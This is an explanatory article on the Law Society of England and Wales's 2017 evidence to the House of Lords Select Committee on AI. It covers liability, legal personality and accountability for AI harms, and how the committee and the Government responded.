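# The Law Society's 2017 evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence

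## The inquiry, the Law Society and the legal ideas involved

In September 2017 the Law Society of England and Wales, the professional body for solicitors, sent written evidence on artificial intelligence (AI) to a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament. The committee had publicly called for submissions, and it published this one under the reference number AIC0152. The Society advised waiting before passing new law on AI, and the committee quoted that advice in its report of April 2018. Lawyers have continued to argue about the underlying problem of who should be responsible when a machine that nobody fully controls injures someone or treats them unfairly.

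### The committee and its questions

The House of Lords appointed its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 29 June 2017 to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI. A select committee takes evidence on a subject and makes recommendations, but it cannot make law. This one had thirteen members, with Lord Clement-Jones as chairman, and had to report by 31 March 2018. The inquiry opened on 19 July with an announcement, the House of Lords' *What are the implications of artificial intelligence?* (2017), in which Clement-Jones said the members wanted to be pragmatic and make recommendations that Government could use.

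The House of Lords' *Call for evidence* (2017) gave respondents seven weeks, most of them in August, to submit by 6 September. On its first page, six sides of A4 is the maximum, but in the instructions at the back that length is only "strongly preferred", and a longer paper needs a one-page summary. Answering all eleven questions in six sides would leave about half a page for each. The committee did not expect respondents to answer them all, and told them to choose which ones to address.

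Most of the questions concerned technology, jobs, public understanding and the market power of companies that hold a great deal of data. Four bear directly on law, ethics, transparency and regulation:

- Question 8: what are the ethical implications of developing and using AI, and how can any negative ones be resolved? The committee suggested privacy, consent, safety, diversity and the effect on democracy as possible topics.
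- Question 9: when is a relative lack of transparency in an AI system ("black boxing") acceptable, and when should it not be permissible?
- Question 10: what role should the Government take, should AI be regulated, and if so how?
- Question 11: what can the UK learn from the policies of other countries and of international bodies such as the European Union?

The committee did not ask about liability, the legal duty to answer for harm, in any of its eleven questions. Lawyers who thought it the main issue had to raise it under ethics or regulation. But the House of Lords' *Oral evidence* shows that on 17 October Lord Levene, a committee member and former chairman of the Lloyd's insurance market, asked three legal witnesses whether existing mechanisms would be enough when an AI system malfunctioned and harmed someone, or whether new ones were needed.

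The committee also asked each respondent to define AI and received dozens of definitions. The House of Lords' *AI in the UK* (2018) adopts the Government's, which describes AI as technologies that perform tasks which would otherwise require human intelligence, such as visual perception, speech recognition and translation. It adds only that AI systems today can usually learn or adapt. This addition matters more to lawyers than the original definition, as explained below.

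The committee received 223 pieces of written evidence and heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions. The House of Lords' *Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee publishes written evidence* lists Microsoft, IBM, the Royal Society, the Information Commissioner's Office and the governments of Canada and Japan among those who, like the Law Society, had sent submissions.

### Whom the Law Society speaks for

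Solicitors are the lawyers whom people and businesses in England and Wales usually consult first, about a contract, a house purchase, a will or a dispute. Barristers, who specialise in arguing cases in court, have a separate professional body. The Law Society's web page *Artificial intelligence (AI) and lawtech* gives its aims as promoting, protecting and supporting solicitors, the rule of law and justice. In a later response to a government white paper on AI, quoted in the law firm Burges Salmon's *The Law Society response to UK Government White Paper on AI regulation*, the Society listed access to justice and support for its members' businesses among its objectives. It is both a public-interest body and a trade body, and its evidence deserves reading with both roles in mind. Its commercial interest does not favour only one approach to the law, because uncertain law and new legislation both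 bring solicitors work.

The Law Society is easy to confuse with two other organisations. The Solicitors Regulation Authority writes and enforces the rules of conduct for solicitors. The Law Society represents solicitors and lobbies the Authority like anyone else. In 2026, for example, it called on the Authority to act on the use of AI in preparing court documents (Thorne, 2026). The Law Commission is the independent statutory body that reviews the law of England and Wales and recommends reform, and it neither represents nor disciplines lawyers. The Lords committee eventually turned to the Law Commission for an answer on liability.

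One reason solicitors had to care about the inquiry was that they use AI themselves. Karen Yeung, then a professor of law at King's College London, told the House of Lords committee that firms were already automating document handling, standard contract drafting and discovery (the search for documents that each side in a lawsuit must hand over). How this would affect the profession was an open question. Writing in the barristers' magazine *Counsel* early in 2017, Melissa Coutinho contrasted two views. The legal futurist Richard Susskind expected professional work to break down into standardised pieces, while Charley Moore, founder of the online service Rocket Lawyer, thought cheaper advice would bring in more clients and require more lawyers. AI use has since spread, and the Law Society (2026) says most firms and solicitors now use it for routine tasks such as drafting and analysing case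 materials.

Solicitors also advise clients about AI. A company that sells a diagnostic tool wants to know what it may have to pay for if the tool is wrong, and the patient wants to know whom to sue. An insurer needs some idea of both before it can set a premium. Yeung expected this work to bring lawyers new revenue and legal questions they would enjoy.

### Liability, legal personality and accountability

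Liability usually means paying compensation. Where the injured person and the person at fault have no contract with each other, the main route to it is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care towards someone to whom care was owed. The claimant has to prove the case on the balance of probabilities, that is, as more likely than not, and it has four parts:

- Duty: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
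- Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same position.
- Causation: but for the breach, the harm would not have happened.
- Foreseeability: the harm was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the breach.

A driver who looks at a phone and hits a cyclist clearly satisfies all four requirements. The defendant can still try to show that an unconnected event intervened and broke the "chain of causation". The duty can extend to people the defendant never dealt with directly. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the case of the snail in the ginger beer bottle, the judges held that a manufacturer could owe a duty to the person who drank the beer, even though a retailer stood between them.

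Under the strict product liability regime in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put a European directive into UK law, a producer is liable for damage caused by a defective product, however careful the producer was. Where suing the producer is impractical, the claimant may be able to sue the importer or, in some cases, the supplier. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper on how existing law applies to AI, says that one purpose of this regime is to place responsibility on those in the supply chain who can best reduce the harm and insure against it. The claimant must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

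That last requirement was already causing difficulties in 2017. That May, the European Commission published the results of a consultation on the directive. *Electronic persons* (Kidman and Turner, 2017) reports that about two-thirds of respondents thought producers of software, apps and algorithms should potentially be liable. They also saw difficulty in allocating liability when products interact with one another or run on self-learning algorithms. More than 58% did not agree that innovative products still under experimentation should be exempt.

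Legal personality is the status of being able to hold rights and duties, make contracts, sue and be sued. People have it, and so do companies. A company can own a van, sign a lease and pay damages from its own funds when it carelessly injures a customer. An AI system has no legal personality in English law, so an injured person must claim against a human being or company behind it. Giving AI systems that status would not by itself help the victim, because the system would also need assets to pay damages. Lord Swinfen, a member of the committee, raised a similar difficulty when he asked the legal witnesses how anyone could punish an algorithm that had no money for a fine and could not go to jail.

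Accountability is wider than liability because it means being identifiable as the one who must explain a decision and answer for it, whether or not compensation is due. The Law Commission gives the example of a public official who refuses a spousal visa. The official must consider relevant matters, such as the state of the relationship, and ignore irrelevant ones, such as the applicant's hair colour. If the applicant challenges the refusal, the official can explain what went into it, and a court can overturn it without anybody paying damages. But if an AI system makes the decision or feeds into it, it may be impossible to find out whether hair colour counted.

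Secrecy can produce the same result as complexity. In *State v Loomis*, a criminal case in Wisconsin, the sentencing court relied in part on a risk score from a commercial program called COMPAS, whose method was a trade secret. The offender argued that this denied him due process. He lost, partly because the score was not the only factor in the sentence, but one judge remarked that the developers had given few answers about how the program worked. Question 9 in the call for evidence covers both kinds of black box, systems whose workings a company keeps secret and systems whose workings its own engineers cannot understand. The committee later used the word "intelligibility" for whether people can understand how an AI system works or why it reached a decision.

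### Why a system that learns is harder to fit

Older AI programs followed rules that experts had written. The same input gave the same output, and if the output was wrong, somebody could in principle find the bad rule and the person who wrote it. In machine learning, developers instead supply data and a training method, and the system derives its own way to get from input to output. It may fail in a case the developers never considered.

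Yeung saw unforeseeable decisions by AI systems as a fundamental problem for negligence law. If even the developer cannot reasonably foresee what the system will decide, she told the House of Lords committee, the chain of causation breaks and the developer is not liable. The system cannot be sued either, so the person it harmed gets nothing. Others have called this a liability gap.

The Law Commission worked through a case that makes the position look less clear-cut. A household robot, which its makers tested thoroughly and trained to avoid people, injures an infant while cleaning. Nobody can find out why, though it may have mistaken the child for rubbish. The makers argue that the accident was not foreseeable because it never occurred in an enormous number of tests. But negligence does not require anyone to foresee the exact mechanism, and even a very small risk can count. It is foreseeable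 enough that a machine moving around the same floor as an infant might hurt it. The claim is more likely to fail on breach, because makers who took every reasonable precaution have not been careless. The family may still go without compensation, but for a different reason from the one Yeung gave.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because Yeung had said earlier in the session that she was discussing decision-making systems with no physical presence, not robots. The kind of harm a heavy object could cause in a nursery is obvious in advance, but the kind that software for sorting loan applications could cause is much less so, and her argument is stronger there. The Law Commission also raised the opposite worry, that if everyone knows learning systems do unexpected things, a court might treat every harm they cause as foreseeable, and foreseeability would then no longer limit anyone's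 liability.

Factual causation is arguably the harder obstacle. A claimant has to show that the harm would not have happened but for something the defendant did badly, such as choosing poor training data or skipping a test. When nobody knows why the system produced its output, nobody can say with confidence that better data would have changed it. Several firms may also have contributed to the system. In the Law Commission's example of a medical diagnosis tool, one company develops the underlying model, another adapts it, a specialist helps prepare the data, a software house builds the program around the model, and a healthcare provider uses it on patients. The provider is closest to the patient but had little say in the design, and the data specialist may have influenced the result more than anyone. The claimant will probably need expensive experts, who will need technical records that the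 companies may protect as trade secrets.

None of this proves that the law is defective. People suffer harm every day for which nobody is liable, because nobody did anything wrong. The Law Commission says that a gap in liability needs filling only if it is unsatisfactory given the purpose of liability.

### The European Parliament's proposals

On 16 February 2017, while the UK was still in the European Union, the European Parliament adopted a resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). Its members thought traditional rules would not suffice once robots could take autonomous decisions, because those rules would not identify who should pay. They asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a law on the questions likely to arise over the next 10 to 15 years, and to examine a range of options. These included compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot,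 modelled on motor insurance, and a compensation fund, with limited liability for makers, owners or users who paid into it. The option that drew attention was to give the most sophisticated robots, "in the long run", a legal status as electronic persons responsible for making good the damage they cause. This was a request to study possibilities, and the Commission was free to decline it. The members were also more cautious about human responsibility than the earlier draft, which Coutinho quoted before the vote. The draft would have lowered other parties' responsibility as a robot's capacity to learn increased. The adopted text instead makes the trainer's responsibility grow with the robot's autonomy, and adds that for the present responsibility must lie with a human. British lawyers were still discussing electronic persons that August, as the deadline for evidence to the Lords approached,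 and question 11, which mentioned the European Union, gave them a chance to comment on the idea.

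## What the Law Society told the committee

Paragraph 374 of the House of Lords report quotes two passages, about 60 words in total, from the Law Society's evidence, which was allowed up to six sides of A4. The Society saw "no obvious reason" for "further legislation or regulation" in response to the growth of AI and "the use of data". It also called AI "still relatively in its infancy" and advised waiting for the technology to grow and develop, so that people could better understand its forms, the possible consequences of using it and "whether there are any genuine regulatory gaps".

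Both passages concern question 10 of the call for evidence, on regulation, and don't show how the Society answered the other ten questions. UK Parliament's *Written evidence volume* (2018), the official collection of submissions to the inquiry, is dated 18 April, two days after the report.

### Liability, legal personality and accountability

The quoted words do not mention liability. The committee discussed liability and legal personality in fourteen paragraphs of its report, citing law firms, academics and technology companies but not the Society. That is weak evidence about what the Society wrote, because the committee had many submissions to choose from. "Legislation" could include a new liability statute, so the general advice implies leaving liability law alone for now. The quotations do not show whether the Society made an exception for any particular kind of harm.

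The 60 words contain no view on legal personality. A general preference for waiting would count against the European Parliament's idea of electronic persons, at least for now. But someone who opposes the idea because a robot has no assets would still oppose it however mature the technology became, and the 60 words don't show whether the Society held that view.

The phrase "the use of data" is the closest the quotations come to mentioning accountability or transparency. In September 2017, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was due to take effect the following year. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, in *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), had expected it to create a "right to explanation", under which people could ask for the reasons behind an automated decision about them. Some scholars denied that the regulation contained any such right, including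 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, whose work Rodrigues lists in a review of UK law in *Law, AI and robotics* (2019). When the Society advised against "further" law on data, this large new law had yet to take effect, and lawyers disagreed about what it would require.

### The argument for waiting

Laid out in steps, with the missing ones supplied, the Society's reasoning looks like this:

1. AI is at an early stage. The Society wrote this outright.
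2. At an early stage, nobody understands the forms and consequences of AI well enough to tell whether existing law leaves gaps. This is close to the Society's wording.
3. New law is worth making only where a gap is genuine. The Society implied this by making gaps the thing to look for.
4. Existing law goes on applying to AI in the meantime. The word "further" suggests as much.
5. Waiting does less harm than legislating too early. The quotations do not include this claim, but the argument fails without it.
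6. Parliament should therefore wait.

The unstated claim about harm has some merit. A statute on AI has to define what it covers, and the committee's respondents had offered dozens of definitions. The statute's definition could be too narrow to include the next kind of system, or so wide that it includes ordinary software.

But the newness of a technology can also be a reason to act. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had worried that policymakers tend to examine new technologies too late to engage with them meaningfully. It hoped its own inquiry would be "soon enough to be productive and late enough to be relevant". Rules are harder to change once a hospital or a bank has built a system into its daily work. In the quoted advice, the Society named no date or event that would end the waiting, and gave nobody the job of looking for gaps. Such advice is hard to prove wrong,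 since in any year there will be some new form of AI that nobody yet understands.

The two passages are also somewhat in tension. If nobody yet understands the consequences of AI, failing to see a reason for new law is poor evidence that there isn't one. The advice is easier to defend if "no obvious reason" means only that the people who want new law have not yet made their case.

Readers have interpreted the Society's evidence in two ways. The committee sorted its witnesses into those who thought existing law was sufficient, those who wanted immediate action and those who proposed a cautious, staged approach. The Society's remark about "no obvious reason" fits the first group, while its advice to wait is closer to the third. The Law Society Gazette, the Society's own magazine, quoted only the advice to wait when it covered the report in April 2018. Rodrigues used the other remark. The review's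 summary attributes to unnamed "legal experts" the view that there is no obvious reason for "further or widespread legislation or regulation", given the infancy of AI. The word "widespread" appears in neither of the Society's passages, but it does appear in evidence from Robert Fisher and six other academics, which the committee quoted immediately after the Society's. The two submissions seem to have been merged into what reads like a consensus of the legal profession.

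### What would count as a genuine gap

The word "genuine" suggests that some apparent gaps are not real. For example, a recruitment program trained on the records of a mostly white workforce might mark down applicants who are not white. The technology is new, but Rodrigues notes that algorithmic discrimination may already breach the Equality Act 2010. By the Society's standard, this is probably not a gap, because an existing rule covers it.

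It is less clear how the Society would view an applicant who has a good claim in law but cannot pursue it because they have no means of finding out how the program scored people. Rodrigues thought the new data protection law could help such claimants to understand a discriminatory data set. If it did not, a lawyer could call the result a regulatory gap or merely a problem of proof, and the phrase "genuine regulatory gaps" does not settle which it is. The Law Commission's later test is whether a gap is unsatisfactory given the purpose of liability, which would at least direct attention to what happens to the applicant.

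Driverless cars are a clearer case. Motor insurance developed to cover drivers' mistakes, but when the car is in full control there may be no driver at fault. In July 2016 the Government proposed to extend compulsory motor insurance to product liability, so that motorists would still have cover after handing control to the vehicle. The courts would still use the existing rules of negligence and product liability to decide who was ultimately responsible. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act, which received Royal Assent on 19 July 2018, then created a new liability scheme for insurers.

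This looks like a genuine gap by the Society's own standard. Before fully driverless cars were on sale, people could describe the form the technology would take, the accident it might cause and the existing arrangement that would not deal with it properly. It is therefore possible to wait until a technology is understood and still act before anyone is hurt.

### The Society's evidence to the Commons in 2016

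The Society had already written to Parliament about this kind of accident, in a submission to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into robotics and AI. The inquiry opened in March 2016 and received 67 written submissions. The Society described a driverless car that causes one form of harm to avoid another. It saw questions of civil and potentially even criminal liability, and of whether the manufacturer, the software developers or the owner should be liable.

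It then considered leaving the courts to work out the answers. Much of English liability law is common law, which judges make by deciding cases. One disadvantage, the Society wrote, is that judges apply legal principles only "after the event when something untoward has already happened", which can be very expensive and stressful for everyone affected. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, Mrs Donoghue drank the ginger beer in August 1928, and the House of Lords ruled on the manufacturer's duty in May 1932. A claimant must suffer harm, find the money to sue and decline to settle before judges can make a rule, and until then manufacturers and insurers have to guess what it will be.

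In 2016, the Society described the drawbacks of leaving liability to the courts. Of its earlier statements, this one fits least well with its 2017 advice that Parliament should wait, because waiting in practice leaves liability to the courts. The Society did not mention those drawbacks in either of the passages that the Lords quoted a year and a half later.

The 2016 evidence was still some way short of demanding legislation. The Society called the delay "one of the disadvantages" of relying on the courts, which implies that doing so could also have advantages. One possible advantage is that a judge works from the facts of a real accident and can adjust a rule when the next accident turns out differently. The Commons committee reported that the choice between case law and new legislation was still under discussion.

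### Christina Blacklaws's speech in June 2017

Three months before the deadline for evidence to the Lords, Christina Blacklaws, the Society's incoming vice-president and director of innovation at the law firm Cripps, spoke at a Society event called "Does your machine mind?", part of London Technology Week. The Law Society Gazette reported her as saying that algorithms were influencing public opinion, markets and, in the United States, judicial decisions, but that there was "no legal framework into which algorithms fit neatly" and no enforcement mechanism. She thought it reasonable to conclude that "we do need something in this space".

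Blacklaws also raised four questions about liability:

- When an algorithm causes harm, who is liable?
- Should the courts use some kind of vicarious liability? This makes one party answer for another's wrong, as an employer does when an employee drives carelessly at work. Blacklaws was concerned that liability might otherwise rest with a few programmers.
- If manufacturers carry the responsibility as a result, what happens when the manufacturing process is complex or the suppliers are in a joint venture? Each company may be able to point to another.
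- What about contributory negligence? Under this rule a court reduces a claimant's damages when the claimant's own carelessness contributed to the harm. A passenger who ignored a car's warning to take the wheel might recover less.

These practical legal questions start from doctrines that English courts already use, which seems to conflict with Blacklaws's remark that "we have nothing". Roger Bickerstaff, a partner at the law firm Bird & Bird who spoke at the same event, pointed out that the Equality Act and product liability legislation already regulated products driven by algorithms. He warned that a statute specific to AI might repeat the "nightmare" of the EU's 1996 directive on databases, and wanted the law to promote transparency so that people could scrutinise algorithms. Bickerstaff was right that some law already applied. Blacklaws's claim was stronger where she used the word "neatly",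 because a doctrine can apply to a new kind of case and still leave the result uncertain.

The Society's evidence that September was closer to Bickerstaff's position than to that of its own incoming vice-president.

### The 2018 report on AI and the profession

The next year the Society published a report for its members on how AI might change legal work. *Artificial intelligence (AI) and the legal profession* describes the report as horizon scanning. The report covers document and contract analysis, support for legal advisers, prediction of case outcomes, analysis of clinical negligence claims and public legal education. Most of these topics concern how solicitors might use AI, whereas the evidence to the Lords concerned what Parliament should do. But the Society also expected "rapid developments" to significantly affect several areas of the law.

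AI can be in its infancy and still develop rapidly, but rapid development shortens the time for which it is safe to wait. According to Legal Futures' *AI “will help law firms make business decisions”, says Law Society report*, the Society had little doubt that AI would begin to affect the profession noticeably within a few years. It asked whether managers were ready to let machines and data override human decisions. This is a question about accountability inside a law firm, because a partner who follows a program's advice against the judgment of colleagues will still be expected to explain that choice to the client. The Society left the "difficult ethical questions" for society to decide, and suggested that the Law Society might be in a unique position to lead the debate. It had launched a public inquiry into algorithms in the justice system the week before.

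### Whether the positions fit together

Most of these statements are consistent because preparing for new law is different from passing it. Blacklaws asked lawyers to look ahead, think about unintended consequences and suggest ideas to lawmakers and judges. A professional body can do all of that while advising Parliament to hold off on legislation. The 2016 evidence also concerned a particular product whose accidents people could picture, whereas AI in general is much less definite. The fairest reading is probably that the Society was open to specific rules for specific harms but doubtful about a general law on AI, although neither quoted passage makes an exception for cars or anything else.

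Some of the conflict remains. Blacklaws complained that there was no enforcement mechanism, which would usually need legal powers behind it. Three months later the Society saw no obvious reason to create more legal powers. The speech may have been a personal view that never became policy, or the Society may have changed its mind over the summer.

In 2016 and June 2017, the Society and its officers treated legal uncertainty about AI as something that was already causing problems. In September 2017, the Society treated much the same uncertainty as a question that would become easier to answer with time. In March 2026 it was still asking for more clarity on liability for AI harms, the Law Society Gazette reported.

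## What the report took up and what it left

The committee agreed with the Society that Parliament should not yet pass a general law on AI. It wanted the question of liability answered quickly and made no recommendation on legal personality. The table compares the Society's two quoted passages with the conclusions in the House of Lords report, HL Paper 100.

| Issue | The Society's quoted advice | The committee's conclusion |
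|---|---|---|
| Regulation | No obvious reason for more; wait to see if there are genuine gaps | No blanket AI regulation "at this stage"; sector regulators to lead (paragraph 386) |
| Liability | Not mentioned | Unclear; the Law Commission should review it as soon as possible (317–318) |
| Legal personality | Not mentioned | No recommendation (314–316) |
| Accountability | Not mentioned, apart from "the use of data" | The Law Commission should at least set principles for accountability and intelligibility (318) |

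### Regulation

The committee divided witnesses on regulation into three groups, and it appears to place the Society with those who thought existing law was sufficient. This reading depends on where the committee quoted the Society in its argument, between techUK, a trade body for more than 950 companies, and Robert Fisher's group of academics. The footnote giving examples of that view lists seven submissions but not the Society's.

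techUK's evidence was very close to the Society's. It argued that concerns about AI centred on data, that data protection law was already sufficient and that the GDPR would strengthen it. It wanted any other concerns to be "fully identified, understood and discussed" before anyone decided whether legislation had a role. Fisher's group argued that most AI sits inside products and systems that regulation and liability law already cover. Bradley Love of the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre, gave as examples the laws against releasing harmful code such as viruses and the laws on faulty products. These arguments suit a surgical robot better than a program that scores loan applicants, because the program may treat people unfairly while working exactly as its maker intended.

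Witnesses who urged caution worried about the harm bad rules could do. Love, whom the committee also quoted on this side, thought the burden of AI-specific regulation might outweigh the competitive advantage of using AI. The law firm Kemp Little said that overly prescriptive legislation could be almost out of date by the time Parliament enacted it. Joseph Reger, a chief technology officer at Fujitsu, said AI did not need regulation because countries were in a race to develop it. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, wanted the Government to step in early with ethical rather than legal frameworks to support self-regulation by industry.

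On the other side, Sarah Morley and David Lawrence of Newcastle University Law School saw an urgent need for policies and regulations on AI and the corporations that make it. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics wanted action to prevent algorithms from perpetuating injustice. The law firm Bristows made a commercial case for regulation, arguing that robust rules help people trust aviation, an inherently risky business, and could do the same for AI. But the committee complained that few witnesses gave it a clear idea of which specific regulations to consider.

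In paragraph 381, the committee set out the arguments against AI-specific regulation that it found persuasive. Chris Reed, professor of electronic commerce law at Queen Mary University of London, thought it was impossible to write one set of rules for all AI. Jerry Fishenden, a visiting professor at the University of Surrey, warned that companies would stop labelling their software "AI". The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge favoured starting from existing data protection law and asking what AI added to it.

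Reed had given a fuller version of the argument in person at the session for legal witnesses, printed in the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*. A law on algorithms as such, Reed said, would cover even a smart fridge that plans its owner's meals, though an owner who dislikes the meals can turn the fridge off. Reed preferred to regulate activities according to their risk. Financial markets are heavily regulated and eBay is not, which is sensible because an investor can lose their life savings and an eBay buyer usually loses a few pounds. Reed could think offhand of only one attempt to regulate a technology in advance that had really worked, the EU's electronic commerce directive, which had mostly made it easier for people to do what they already wanted.

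The other two legal witnesses were less relaxed. Karen Yeung agreed that some law already applied to AI in particular contexts, but said that firms were using it to make consequential decisions about people and that in some ways it was too late to prevent this. Jeremy Barnett, a barrister specialising in regulation, wanted a regulator for algorithms with real powers and pointed to what the Health and Safety Executive had done for construction sites. Some written submissions also called for a dedicated regulator. Others said it would overlap with existing regulators, which could learn about AI instead.

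The committee agreed with Reed that blanket AI regulation "would be inappropriate" at this stage, and that existing sector regulators were best placed to consider any rules that might be needed later. It also gave the Government Office for AI and the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation the job of looking for gaps in regulation, which the Society's quoted advice had not assigned to anyone. The committee recognised that the extra work might be a substantial burden on existing regulators, and asked for the National Audit Office's advice on funding them. It also proposed five ethical principles that could underpin regulation if the country ever needed it.

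The committee would very likely have reached the same conclusion without the Society's evidence. techUK made the same argument, and Kemp Little, Fisher's group and Reed made much of it too. When the committee listed the arguments that had persuaded it, the Society's was not among them. Still, it probably helped that the solicitors' professional body saw no need for new law, since lawyers might have been expected to notice a gap.

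### Liability

The committee was much less patient about liability, saying in paragraph 311 that it needed addressing "as soon as possible", so that it would neither hold back the adoption of AI nor be settled too late for much of the technology's development. The reasons were partly commercial. The Royal College of Radiologists said liability was often described as a hurdle that society must clear before AI becomes widespread. The technology entrepreneur Mike Lynch called a liability framework and insurance "vital". A hospital that cannot tell whether it will have to pay for a misdiagnosis may decide not to buy AI software, even if no regulation prevents it from doing so.

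Several witnesses who opposed regulating AI still wanted clearer liability law. Reger, who thought AI needed no regulation, also said that liability, responsibility and accountability needed a new definition "very soon", because products were already reaching the market. The chip designer Arm, whose submission was one of seven listed as finding existing law adequate, asked what would happen when an AI machine made a harmful decision and nobody could easily work out how. These positions are compatible, because regulation sets out in advance what a company must do, while liability law decides who pays afterwards. A company may want little regulation because it expects liability law to be clear. The Society could have taken the same view, since a request for a review of liability is not a request for legislation.

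Kemp Little said that AI challenges existing law's tests of reasonable conduct and foreseeability "in a fundamental way", because it is hard to understand how a system arrived at its decision. The firm suggested deciding what the answers on civil and criminal responsibility should be, and recognising that the existing legal framework might not produce them.

Reed thought courts would always be able to use existing mechanisms to find somebody liable or not liable, but that the evidence would be hard to get. After a crash involving a self-driving car, the claimant might blame the designer of the technology, the designer of the car or the operator who failed to intervene. Deciding between them could require information from designers in another country, which would make litigation "horribly expensive, slow, and very difficult". Yeung accepted that the courts would have to find a solution, but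 said that by then somebody would already have been harmed. The Society had made much the same complaint about judge-made law in its 2016 evidence to the Commons.

Reed and Yeung were partly answering different questions. A court that finds nobody liable has still decided the case, so Reed can be right that the law always gives an answer even if Yeung's injured claimant gets nothing. Reed also made a stronger claim, that there will always be someone using the algorithm "on whom responsibility can be placed". That is true if Parliament or the courts are willing to hold that person responsible. But a user is liable in negligence only if they were careless, and a doctor who follows a well-tested diagnostic program may not have been.

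Barnett, the third lawyer in the session, said there was no gap in the law for the time being. He described the crash of the trading firm Knight Capital, whose automated system lost $450 million in half an hour. According to Barnett, American regulators concluded that the firm had used the algorithm before testing it properly. That is an ordinary human failing, and existing law can deal with it. Barnett expected a gap to open when such systems traded with one another in clusters and nobody could predict the result. This was more useful than saying generally that AI was in its infancy, because it gave the committee something specific to watch for. The committee did not quote it in its paragraphs on liability.

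It also left out Reed's remedies for expensive litigation, although it quoted the evidence's warning about the problem. A bill on self-driving vehicles would have made insurers pay the injured person first and dispute liability with others later. New Zealand compensates people for injuries without requiring them to prove fault. Reed called these easy answers for physical injury, and said decision-making systems that discriminate against people were a much harder problem.

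Witnesses from industry disagreed as well. Mark Taylor of Dyson did not foresee any of the company's products falling outside existing legislation. Paul Clarke of the online grocer Ocado wondered whether the accountable party would be whoever supplied the data, built the AI, validated it or operated it, and expected the courts to spend a long time deciding this case by case. They may both have been right about their own business, because liability is easier to assign for a vacuum cleaner with a known manufacturer than for a system with four possible defendants.

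In paragraph 317 the committee concluded that it was not clear "to us, nor to our witnesses" whether the law needed new mechanisms. Some witnesses had been clear, however. Reed and Taylor were confident that existing mechanisms would do, while Reger was equally confident that they would not. Their disagreement was a good reason to ask a neutral expert. The committee asked the Law Commission to consider whether existing legislation was adequate, to recommend remedies where appropriate and "at the very least" to establish clear principles for accountability and intelligibility.

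Two legal publications accurately reported different chapters of the committee's report, and readers could come away with opposite impressions. New Law Journal's *How to sue a robot?* (2018) told lawyers that reforms to liability law might be necessary, while the Law Society Gazette, as described above, picked out the Society's advice to wait.

### Legal personality

The committee gave legal personality three paragraphs, after a short account of the European Parliament's proposals. One group of academics wrote that the development of AI and robotics might make legislation on the question necessary. Morley and Lawrence said that giving AI legal status would affect responsibility and liability in many ways. Without it, they said, the Government would have to decide whether developers or owners were legally responsible. They added that there might be issues of criminal liability.

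Parliament could in theory make an AI system a legal person and still hold its developer liable, much as company directors can be personally liable for some wrongs even though the company is a legal person. It could also refuse AI systems that status and leave the courts to apply the existing rules to developers and owners.

Yeung answered that whether to grant machines legal personality depends on why the question is being asked. Lawmakers should first decide how to distribute loss and responsibility, including whether compensation should depend on negligence, and then ask whether legal personality would help. For example, making a machine a legal person does little for victims if a no-fault fund already pays them. Reed rejected the premise, arguing that law applies to humans and how they use technology.

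Barnett was the witness most open to making an algorithm a legal person. In what he called a "rather mischievous" paper, he and his colleagues had suggested that a court might try an algorithm as a backstop, much as it can try a company for corporate manslaughter. He was worried about cases where the owner had gone bankrupt or disappeared while the algorithm carried on learning. When Lord Swinfen asked how anyone could punish an algorithm, Barnett proposed a kill switch. Turning the algorithm off would prevent further harm but would not compensate anyone, and a regulator could order it without making the algorithm a legal person.

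The committee quoted Yeung, Reed, and Morley and Lawrence, left out Barnett, and made no recommendation on legal personality. The Law Commission could have considered the question as part of its review of liability, but the committee did not ask it to. That choice is defensible on Yeung's reasoning, because legal personality is one possible tool for allocating losses and the committee had not decided how to allocate them.

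### Accountability and intelligibility

The committee opened its discussion of liability by asking who should be accountable for a decision on a mortgage, a diagnosis or a manoeuvre by an automated vehicle. It then used "accountability" and "liability" almost interchangeably until its request to the Law Commission. The difference matters because someone refused a mortgage may have no claim for damages but would still want to know the reason for the refusal.

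The committee went further on explainability than its conclusion on blanket AI regulation suggests. The UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) reprints the committee's recommendations. In paragraph 105, the committee called it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. Where this was not yet possible, as with some deep neural networks, developers might have to delay particular uses. The committee also said regulators should have the power to require more transparent AI in safety-critical settings, even if it was less accurate.

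The Society had advised lawmakers to wait while the technology developed, but the committee wanted to delay the use of opaque systems that have serious effects on people. It did not propose a statute to enforce this. Instead, it asked the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and expert bodies to produce guidance, which it said the industry should seek to adopt.

The Government was unconvinced. It replied that transparency was important, but that too much emphasis on it might deter development and that achieving it would be prohibitively difficult in some cases, such as deep learning. It pointed instead to the Data Protection Act 2018. Under the Act, when a machine alone makes a legally required decision that significantly affects someone, the organisation must tell the person, who then has 21 days to ask for reconsideration or a fresh decision with human involvement. This gives people a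 real way to challenge a machine's decision, but it is narrower than the committee's standard because it does not cover decisions an official makes on a program's advice, and a fresh decision does not explain the old one.

### The Government's reply on regulation and liability

The Government published its response on 28 June 2018. It agreed with the committee on blanket AI regulation. It promised a ministerial working group to look for areas where regulation needed to adapt, and a £10 million fund to help regulators develop new approaches.

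The committee asked for the Law Commission to review liability as soon as possible. The UK Government said it "welcomes" the recommendation, and that where errors by AI harmed people or businesses, "remedial action should be undertaken", without saying by whom. Three new bodies, the Office for AI, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the AI Council, would consider the committee's concerns and "as appropriate, engage the Law Commission". The Government set no date for this. The Law Commission published its general discussion paper on AI in July 2025.

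The Government accepted the recommendation that matched the Society's advice but left open the one that departed from it. In practice, this meant waiting to act on liability in general, which the committee had specifically advised against.

### The debate of November 2018 and the 2020 follow-up

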